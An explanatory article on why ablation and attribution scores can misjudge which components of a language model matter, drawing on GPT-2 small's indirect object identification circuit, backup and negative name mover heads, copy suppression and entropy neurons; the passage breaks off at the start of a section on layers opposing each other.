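# Why ablation can misjudge which parts of a language model matter

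## What do ablation and attribution scores measure?

Ablation tests how much a part of a neural network contributes to what the network does. A researcher removes the part, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares ablation to standard methods in neuroscience and notes that some researchers have proposed it as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability. Attribution scores take less computation because they estimate the effect of removing a part, often from gradients, without actually removing it. Both methods give each part a score, and researchers credit the behaviour to the parts with the largest scores.

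These scores can mislead in two ways. Some parts of a language model make its answer less likely, and a search for parts that support the answer misses them. Other parts change their output when one part is removed, which can make the removed part look less important than it was.

### Components, logits and the margin

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Much of the research on ablation relies on one small task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences built on one pattern, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this task.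 GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

Inside the model, each token position has its own vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and treats it as a communication channel, because all the layers communicate through it and it does no processing of its own.

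The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which mainly move information from one token's residual stream to another's. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of simple units called neurons. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the outputs, so a researcher can treat a single head as a part with its own output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the word *component* for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a head, a whole layer or one neuron.

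After the last layer, the model normalises (rescales) the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

For the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues measured the *logit difference*, or margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The margin equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The probability of the right name averaged only 49% because the model also gives some probability to other tokens.

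When measures of performance disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. This is mainly because what a component adds to the residual stream changes the logit difference by an amount that depends little on what other components have added. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise both names equally, such as one that only signals that a name is due. But if a damaged model already favours the wrong name, further indiscriminate damage lowers that name's logit too and can look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

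### Direct effect and total effect

Because the final stream is a sum, the answer's logit splits into a sum as well, with one term for each component:

logit of the answer = w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ + b

Here cᵢ is the vector that component i adds at the last position, w is the direction in the stream that raises the answer's logit, and b is a constant. For the margin, w is the direction for "Mary" minus the direction for "John". Rushing and Nanda call the term w·cᵢ the *direct effect* of component i. A researcher can compute it from a single run of the intact model.

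Splitting the logits into a share for each layer requires a simplification, because normalisation divides the stream by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so the step from stream to logit isn't linear. McGrath and colleagues fix the factor at its value in the intact run, which makes the layers' shares exactly additive for that run.

A component can also matter without writing anything towards the answer. Wang and colleagues found four heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small that steer the attention of later heads away from the repeated name, "John". What these four heads contribute reaches the output by way of the later heads, as an *indirect effect*. The *total effect* takes in both routes. To measure it, a researcher replaces the component's output, lets the model recompute everything that comes after, and compares the new margin with the old one. (There is an intermediate technique,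 path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced: it replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, for instance the one that runs straight to the logits.)

Subtracting the ablated margin from the intact one gives a score that can be compared with the direct effect. The score is positive for a component that supports the answer and negative for one that opposes it. Rushing and Nanda subtract in the opposite order, so a supportive head appears in their results as a negative change in the logit.

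### What takes the place of the missing output

Later layers need a vector as input, so a researcher who removes a component has to replace its output with another vector. *Zero ablation* uses a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results. They attributed the noise to zero being an arbitrary value, since a head's average output may be far from zero and later components may have come to rely on that average as a constant.

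*Mean ablation* replaces the component's output with its average over a set of texts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same, so the choice of texts determines what is removed. An average over the Mary and John sentences would still carry the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences built on the same templates with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and no single answer is right.

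*Resample ablation* replaces a component's output with the output it produced on some other input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, following an argument that zeros and averages push the model too far from any state it could really be in. The drawback is variance. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each measurement, and the effect still differed a good deal from one replacement to the next.

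Ablation scores for the same head can differ widely depending on what replaces its output. Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin of "Mary" over "John" by copying "Mary", and nothing else in the model reacts to it. Replacing its output with zeros lowers the margin by 3. Replacing it with the head's output from a sentence where the right answer is "John" lowers the margin by 6, because the head now adds 3 in favor of "John". Both scores are correct, since an ablation score compares the component's actual output with a particular substitute.

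The choice of substitute also determines which components ablation can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping outputs between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This picks out components that respond to which leader is named. A component that only registers that the answer should be a country has the same output on both prompts, so swapping that output changes nothing and the component's score is zero. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the ablation method reversed the ranking of the techniques being compared.

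### Damaging a clean run, or restoring a damaged one

Resample ablation is one of two forms of *activation patching*, which copies internal values ("activations") from one run of the model into another. The researcher picks a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some key detail. The researcher can then copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, or from the corrupted run into the clean one.

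*Noising* copies a value from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the behaviour breaks, the original value was necessary for it. *Denoising* copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted one. If the behaviour comes back, that value was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two methods are not symmetric. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" in response to the combination of the two words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

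Noising identifies every component in this example, because corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding destroys the prediction. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover the prediction, because the neuron also needs "Peace" and that position still holds a random word. Restoring the neuron does recover it, even with the head still corrupted, because the neuron's clean value was computed in a run where the head was intact. So when restoring a late component recovers the prediction, the effect may include the work of everything before it.

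### Estimating the change from a gradient

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every value a researcher wants to test. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron values, counting each neuron once per position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024).

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the margin changes when that activation changes slightly. If the rate stayed constant all the way to the substitute value, then multiplying it by the size of the change would give the effect of the patch. For noising, the estimate is

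estimated change in margin ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the activation in the clean run, a′ its value in the corrupted run, L the margin, and the gradient comes from the clean run. One run on each prompt and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) provide all the ingredients for every component at once. Nanda reckons the saving at roughly 30,000-fold for testing each head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

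This is a straight-line approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the model's response becomes more curved. Nanda found it decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as an entire residual stream. He presents it as a tool for narrowing down candidates, which researchers then check with real patching. A score that is too high does little harm in that case, because researchers will catch the error when they patch the component. A score that is wrongly close to zero is worse, because the component is left off the list and never tested.

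The method of averaging scores also matters. A component might raise the margin by 2 on one prompt and lower it by 2 on another, which would give it a plain average of zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. Their score then measures the size of a component's influence but not its direction, which they accept because they are interested in magnitude.

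### From scores to circuits

Researchers usually rank components to find a *circuit*, a subset of the components, and often of the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) stress that this term is operational, because what counts as a circuit depends on how one divides up the model, selects the pieces and tests the result. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for circuits. Below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average margin of whatever is running. Running C means ablating every component outside it.

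A circuit is *faithful* if it performs like the full model, which means the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, the gap was 0.46 against a full margin of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts tasks on a common scale by computing (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's on clean prompts and b′ is the full model's on corrupted ones. The score is 1 when the circuit matches the full model on clean prompts, and 0 when it does no better than the full model on corrupted ones.

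A circuit can be faithful and still omit half of the relevant components. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone passes the faithfulness test perfectly. The *completeness* test detects the omission. It requires that removing any subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model leave similar margins, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. If C₁ is the proposed circuit and all of it is removed from both, the circuit has nothing left while the full model can still use C₂, so C₁ fails the test. In practice, researchers test only a sample of subsets, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million.

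*Minimality* guards against the opposite fault, including irrelevant components in the circuit. For each component v, there should be some set K of other circuit components such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. Removing K first accounts for duplicates. In the model with two parallel circuits, removing any one component changes nothing, so a test that removed components one at a time would reject them all. Once C₂ is removed, however, every component of C₁ is necessary.

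### A case where all the scores agree

In a hypothetical model with three components and no normalisation step, component A adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, B adds 1 and C subtracts 1. No component takes another's output as input. The wrong answer's logit stays at 0, so the correct answer's logit and its margin over the wrong answer are both 3. Ablating a component here means setting its output to zero.

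| Component | Direct effect | Margin after ablation | Drop in margin | Drop estimated from gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| B | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

The gradient column is exact because the margin is a sum. One more unit from any component raises the margin by one unit, so the gradient is always 1, and multiplying it by the change in A's output, from 3 to 0, gives a fall of 3. Denoising gives the same score, because restoring A when all three components are at zero raises the margin by 3. Removing A and B together lowers the margin by 4, the sum of their separate scores. Testing completeness adds no information in a model like this one, because the components outside a circuit contribute the same amount whatever one removes from inside it, so the gap between circuit and model never changes.

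This agreement depends on two assumptions, either of which can fail. The first is that no component's output changes when another is removed, so B and C still write +1 and −1 after A is gone. Rushing and Nanda likewise state that ablating a real head changes the logit by exactly the change in the head's direct effect if no later component depends on its output. The second assumption is that each score keeps its sign. The signed scores add up to the margin of 3, but their absolute values add up to 5 and no longer distinguish B, which helps the answer, from C, which hurts it.

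## What happened when the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small were removed?

Both assumptions fail in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found three attention heads that make most of the direct contribution to the score for "Mary". When they ablated all three, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little now contributed much more, and two heads that normally lower the score for "Mary" lowered it less.

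### How the model picks the name

Wang and colleagues made the test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. One example is "Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other.

Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 heads in seven classes, though they give the number of heads as 28 in their conference abstract. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with heads and layers numbered from zero.

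| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the token that follows it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to mark the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the mark to the last position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
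| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John", determine which name gets copied. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences where the two names had swapped roles, the margin fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

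Because GPT-2 small relies on repetition, repeating the correct name can also make it rank the wrong one higher. When an extra sentence in the middle of the prompt mentioned "Mary" a second time, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

### Finding the heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first using path patching to look for heads that directly affected the margin. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and recorded every head's output in both runs. They then ran the normal sentence again with that head's output taken from the unrelated-names run and all other heads held at their normal values, so only the MLP layers could change in response. If the margin dropped, the head had been pushing it towards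 "Mary" without going through any other head.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Swapping out heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the margin, and swapping out 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

The three helpful heads placed an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

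The two harmful heads also copied names, but with the sign reversed, so they made the name they attended to less likely. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of what these heads write, the attended name was among the top five predictions 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They guessed that these heads help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction raises the training loss sharply.

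### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues had found several heads doing much the same job in every class so far, so they wondered whether they had missed any name movers. To check, they mean-ablated the three known name movers together. If no other head could copy the name, the margin should have fallen sharply. To their surprise, it fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had made small direct contributions to predicting "Mary" in the intact model now made the largest ones. The negative name movers lowered the model's preference for "Mary" less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it.

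Both changes help preserve the margin, but only the first involves other heads taking over the copying. A head that stops subtracting 1 from the margin raises it by 1, just as a head that starts adding 1 does. The search for missed copies found both changes because the second round of path patching covered every head, whether it raised or lowered the margin.

Which heads count as backups is partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads that had an effect above 2% after the ablation and didn't already belong to another class, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Some S-inhibition heads also had a positive direct effect after the ablation. The eight backup heads also behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John".

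Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have changed their output, because 9.6 and 9.9 run in parallel with them and 10.0 is in a later layer. If their direct effects grew, the growth must have come from what happened to their outputs afterwards, in the MLP layers or the final normalisation.

### How the circuit did on its own tests

As part of the paper's minimality test, Wang and colleagues recorded the margin as they removed heads from the circuit one after another, with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated. The margin starts at 2.62, below the 3.10 that the faithfulness result implies, so the figures from this test are best compared only with each other.

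Removing 9.9 lowered the margin to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well lowered it to 1.91, but removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised it to 2.11. Removing six of the backups one by one then brought it down to 0.81. In total, removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.51, and removing the six backups lowered it by 1.30. That ranking depends a lot on the order of removal, because the backups had already taken over by the time they were ablated. The largest single drop among the six, 0.42, came from removing 11.2, one of the heads that attends mainly to "John" in the intact model.

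The same test shows how strongly the negative heads suppress the answer. Removing head 10.7 alone raised the margin from 2.62 to 3.27, removing head 11.10 alone raised it to 3.13, and removing both raised it to 4.07. The joint rise of 1.45 is larger than the sum of the two separate rises (1.16), which suggests that heads opposing the answer can also compensate for one another.

Wang and colleagues next tested the circuit's completeness. When they removed the same random subset or the same whole class of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two margins stayed close. But a greedy search, which added heads to the removed subset one at a time to widen the gap, found subsets that made the margins differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's margin. One of these subsets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues couldn't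 find a clear meaning in such mixtures, so they knew the circuit was incomplete but not which parts were missing.

They also built a simpler circuit for comparison, with no backups, no negative heads and fewer of the early heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, closer than the 0.46 of the 26-head circuit. Anyone who judged by faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler circuit and missed both groups. The omission became visible when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes, because the full model then kept a much higher margin than the simple circuit did. (The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.)

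### Measuring the hand-over in 2026

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal using zero ablation and a single sentence template. They measured how much each group of heads wrote directly towards "Mary" over "John" before and after it. The intact model's margin was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it to 2.29, a drop of 11%. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5% because the sentences and the type of ablation differ.

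| Source of the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

If the rest of the model had stayed the same, the margin would have fallen by 2.52, almost to zero, but changes elsewhere made up about 2.24 of that. Gong and colleagues attribute the small drop to the backups, but in their own figures the backups account for only half of the compensation. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined effect changed from lowering the model's preference for "Mary" to raising it.

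This group includes the two negative name movers. Gong and colleagues report only a total for the 133 heads, so the negative heads' share is unknown, but other evidence suggests that it matters. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) tried to predict the effect of ablating several heads at once and tested three pairs of head groups for interactions. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers improved the predictions most.

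Some of the growth in the table may come from rescaling. Gong and colleagues used each run's own normalisation factor, so a head's measured contribution can grow even if its output stays the same.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response supports the margin by removing the name movers and freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The response therefore does support the margin, although the loss is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained. The two numbers needn't match, because normalisation can still enlarge a frozen output and later heads can react to the freezing.

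Gong and colleagues also removed the two groups separately and together:

| Heads removed | Drop in margin | Sum of drops when each head is removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times the damage predicted from their separate scores. By these ablation scores, the backups as a group look slightly more important than the name movers, even though the name movers write more than four times as much towards "Mary" in the intact model. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the margin remained.

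The backups were active before anything was removed. Their direct contribution in the intact model was +0.57 in the table, more than a fifth of the margin, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. They also attended to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.19 against 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6, for example, contributed +0.07 in the intact model and +0.21 after the removal.

The backup heads also mattered more as more name movers were removed. With all three name movers in place, ablating a single backup lowered the margin by an average of 0.046. The average drop rose to 0.059 with one name mover removed, 0.083 with two and 0.102 with all three.

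### How far the case generalises

This one clear case shows that a component can write most of the answer and still have a small ablation score, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether compensation is usually so nearly complete. The answer here is also unusually easy to score, because the sentences contain only two names and the model gives one a much higher probability.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Most of the name movers and backups raised the logit of the correct next token, and the negative heads lowered it. The heads therefore seem to copy, or oppose copying, beyond sentences about names.

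The averages don't show how results vary within the task. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) ran the model on about 9 million sentences, covering every combination of names, places and objects for one of the two name orders in the original templates. The model failed for a noticeable fraction of the names, including "Lisa". It can fail in such cases and still have an average margin of 3.56, so a circuit that reproduces the average may not explain the failures.

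The role of the MLP layers is also unclear. Wang and colleagues left them intact in the main experiments. In a side test, ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these layers together lowered the margin to −1.1. Single ablations may understate the importance of these layers too, though Wang and colleagues didn't investigate why.

A brief analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, also found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. Some of them didn't attend to either name, so the roles identified in GPT-2 small don't apply exactly to the larger model.

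Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. They didn't test this explanation, and they left open whether similar compensation occurs outside this case.

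## What do negative components do?

The two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small look like a defect in the Mary and John task because they lower the score of the correct name. But on ordinary text, the model predicts slightly worse without one of them, head 10.7. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on OpenWebText, an open-source reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and concluded that its main role is to stop the model from naively repeating words that already appear in the text.

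### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues use the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the prompt.
2. At the last position, head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

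The same steps occur in the Mary and John sentences, but there the copied word, "Mary", is the right answer, and the suppression is too weak to change the top prediction. A head can therefore oppose the right answer in a narrow task and still help the model on average.

To see how much of the head's benefit comes from this mechanism, McDougall and colleagues examined the 5% of predictions that changed most when they ablated it. These accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In a sample of them, 80% fitted the pattern: a word from the context was among the model's ten most confident predictions before the head acted, the head attended to that word more than to almost any other, and the word was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" continues with "passwords", but the earlier layers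 predict "Adobe" again.

The head's average benefit is small. Ablating its direct path to the output raised the loss by about 0.01, on a loss of roughly 3.03, and the head made almost as many predictions worse as it made better. Such frequent harm isn't unusual for a late head, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

### Evidence from the weights

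One set of weights in an attention head determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and another determines what it writes after attending to them. McDougall and colleagues tested both sets on the model's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, without using any text.

In a calculation where head 10.7 attended entirely to a single token, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most for 84.7% of tokens. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. Sometimes the head suppressed a variant even more strongly, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons".

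To test the attention weights, McDougall and colleagues gave the head the vector that represents a prediction of a given token and calculated which token the head would attend to most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, that was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score predictions, so the head might only have been matching similar vectors. To check this, they repeated the test with the vector for an input token instead. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to what the model is about to predict.

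### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. An attention head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token it attends to. They kept only the vectors from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then reduced each remaining vector to the part that lowered the logit of the token it came from.

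They compared this partial ablation with a full mean ablation of the head's direct effect. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

share explained = 1 − D(partial ablation) / D(full ablation)

Each D is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions. The share was 76.9%, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

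McDougall and colleagues present 76.9% as a minimum, but other measures in their appendices support this less. The partial ablation recovers 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, where gains and harms cancel, but only 45% when every change counts at its absolute size. Each half of the procedure also recovers more than 50% of the divergence for many other heads, so a high score isn't specific to copy suppression. In a stricter test, they recomputed the head's attention using only the direction in the stream that represents each token's prediction. This recovered 25%, or 61% after they included related words and fitted two adjustment factors for every token. Copy suppression is clearly a large part of what head 10.7 does, but its measured share varies with the test.

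### Why removing a name mover weakens suppression

In step 2, the head attends to "Mary" because earlier components predict "Mary". Without the name movers, that prediction is weaker, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the negative heads received from the name movers with values from sentences about unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to both names. The difference in attention between the right and wrong names was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

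In the hypothetical model, A adds 3 to the margin, B adds 1 and C subtracts 1. Suppose now that C always subtracts a third of what A adds. The intact margin is still 3. Removing A takes away its 3 but also stops C from subtracting 1, so the margin falls to 1. A's ablation score is therefore 2, which is less than its direct effect of 3 even though no other component has taken over its role.

In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair comes from weaker suppression. For each component downstream of the name movers, they recorded its direct contribution to the margin before the ablation (x) and after it (y). Component c's share of the self-repair is

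(y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all the downstream components. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. (The text describes an ablation of all three name movers, but the caption of the matching figure mentions only those in layer 9, which would leave out head 10.0.) The figure is a share of the total change in later components, so it doesn't mean that the negative heads restored 39% of what the name movers had contributed.

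It is also consistent with the measurements by Gong and colleagues, in which about half of the compensation came from heads outside the backup group, including the negative heads.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 has less to suppress once head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, so it suppresses more when 10.7 is missing. This would explain why, in Wang and colleagues' circuit, removing both heads raised the margin by more than the sum of the rises from removing each one alone.

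### Negative heads and backup heads

When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues found this by testing 141 names, using the weights that connect the name movers to later heads to work out how a copied name affects attention.

| Head type | Name movers present | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends strongly to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit less |
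| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" and adds little to its logit | Attends more to "Mary" and raises its logit more |

Both responses raise the margin, but a researcher can tell them apart by measuring the head's direct effect in the intact model. That effect is well below zero for a negative head but not for a backup head.

The two types also seem to respond to different signals. The name movers' output has a part that directly represents the prediction "Mary" and a remainder that doesn't. Removing the first part from what the backup heads receive changed most of them very little. The negative heads do respond to the first part, but not only to it. In an analysis of head 10.7's attention, the remainder mattered slightly more than the first part for both layer 9 name movers. McDougall and colleagues don't know what information the remainder carries, so the three-step account is incomplete even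 in the task where it works best.

### What opposition might be for

Knowing what head 10.7 does in the trained model doesn't explain why training produced it. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories. The first is hedging, which Wang and colleagues had also suggested. McDougall and colleagues add that a nearly certain model gains almost nothing from more confidence, even if it is right. As this theory predicts, head 10.7 spreads probability over more tokens, while most heads concentrate it. Their chart of each head's contribution also shows 10.7 reducing overconfidence, although they write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts the chart. They caution that the head's effect on confidence could be a by-product.

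The second theory is that the heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear once they have already appeared, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and later heads may learn to suppress the copies. The "love and war" example fits this theory. Function words are no more likely after one appearance, and the heads suppress them only weakly, but this fits all the theories and so doesn't help to choose between them.

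The third theory is that negative heads counteract a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and score predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which don't share the matrix. Those models were trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected of causing backup heads. Researchers could test the theories by checking whether the heads appear at the same time as copying during training.

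There is stronger evidence of hedging in a different kind of component, the *entropy neuron*. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies these neurons, a small group in the final layer that write large vectors into directions the unembedding matrix almost ignores. The vectors barely affect any logit directly, but they make the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the logits shrink. If the divisor grows by 10%, a margin of 3.56 falls to 3.24, but "Mary" still ranks first.

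To isolate this route, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the normalisation factor free to change and once with it fixed, which measures only the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small part of the total. A direct effect computed with a fixed normalisation factor can therefore miss a component that lowers every margin.

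Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including LLaMA2 7B. They also found that neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong, as expected if they hedge. Some entropy neurons reduce confidence when the model is continuing a repeated sequence, where copying is usually correct but occasionally leads to a high loss.

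Other neurons, called *suppression neurons*, lower the logits of particular tokens. According to McDougall and colleagues, Bills and colleagues found them with an automated method in 2023, and Voita and colleagues found them by hand the same year. Stolfo and colleagues describe *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little help. A shift towards common tokens would make a rare correct answer less likely, even though the neuron isn't responding to that answer in particular.

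*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found something similar in a task where models learn labels from examples in the prompt. In Qwen and SmolLM3, the final MLP layers pushed towards the label that appeared most often, and so against switching to the other label.

Suppression can also rule out options. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a model that places digits in a grid. Some of its heads lower the logit of a digit across a column that already contains it, and slightly raise it in neighbouring columns. These heads help the correct digit by lowering its competitors' logits.

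Any of these explanations could account for a negative score on one task, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how the component behaves on ordinary text.

### Copy suppression in other models

The conference version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compares heads in several model families on the name task and on repeated sequences of random tokens. Among heads that opposed the right answer on both tasks, those that opposed it more strongly on one tended to oppose it more strongly on the other. This suggests that the heads carry out the same general mechanism on both tasks. Such heads appeared in models as large as Pythia-6B.

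The effect was weaker in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. Some heads still suppressed copies on ordinary text, but their direct effects were much smaller, perhaps because models with more heads spread copy suppression across them. On the name task, the heads no longer divided into positive and negative groups. So the 39% figure may not hold for larger models, even if they also suppress copies.

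### Opposing the previous layer

Whole layers can also oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

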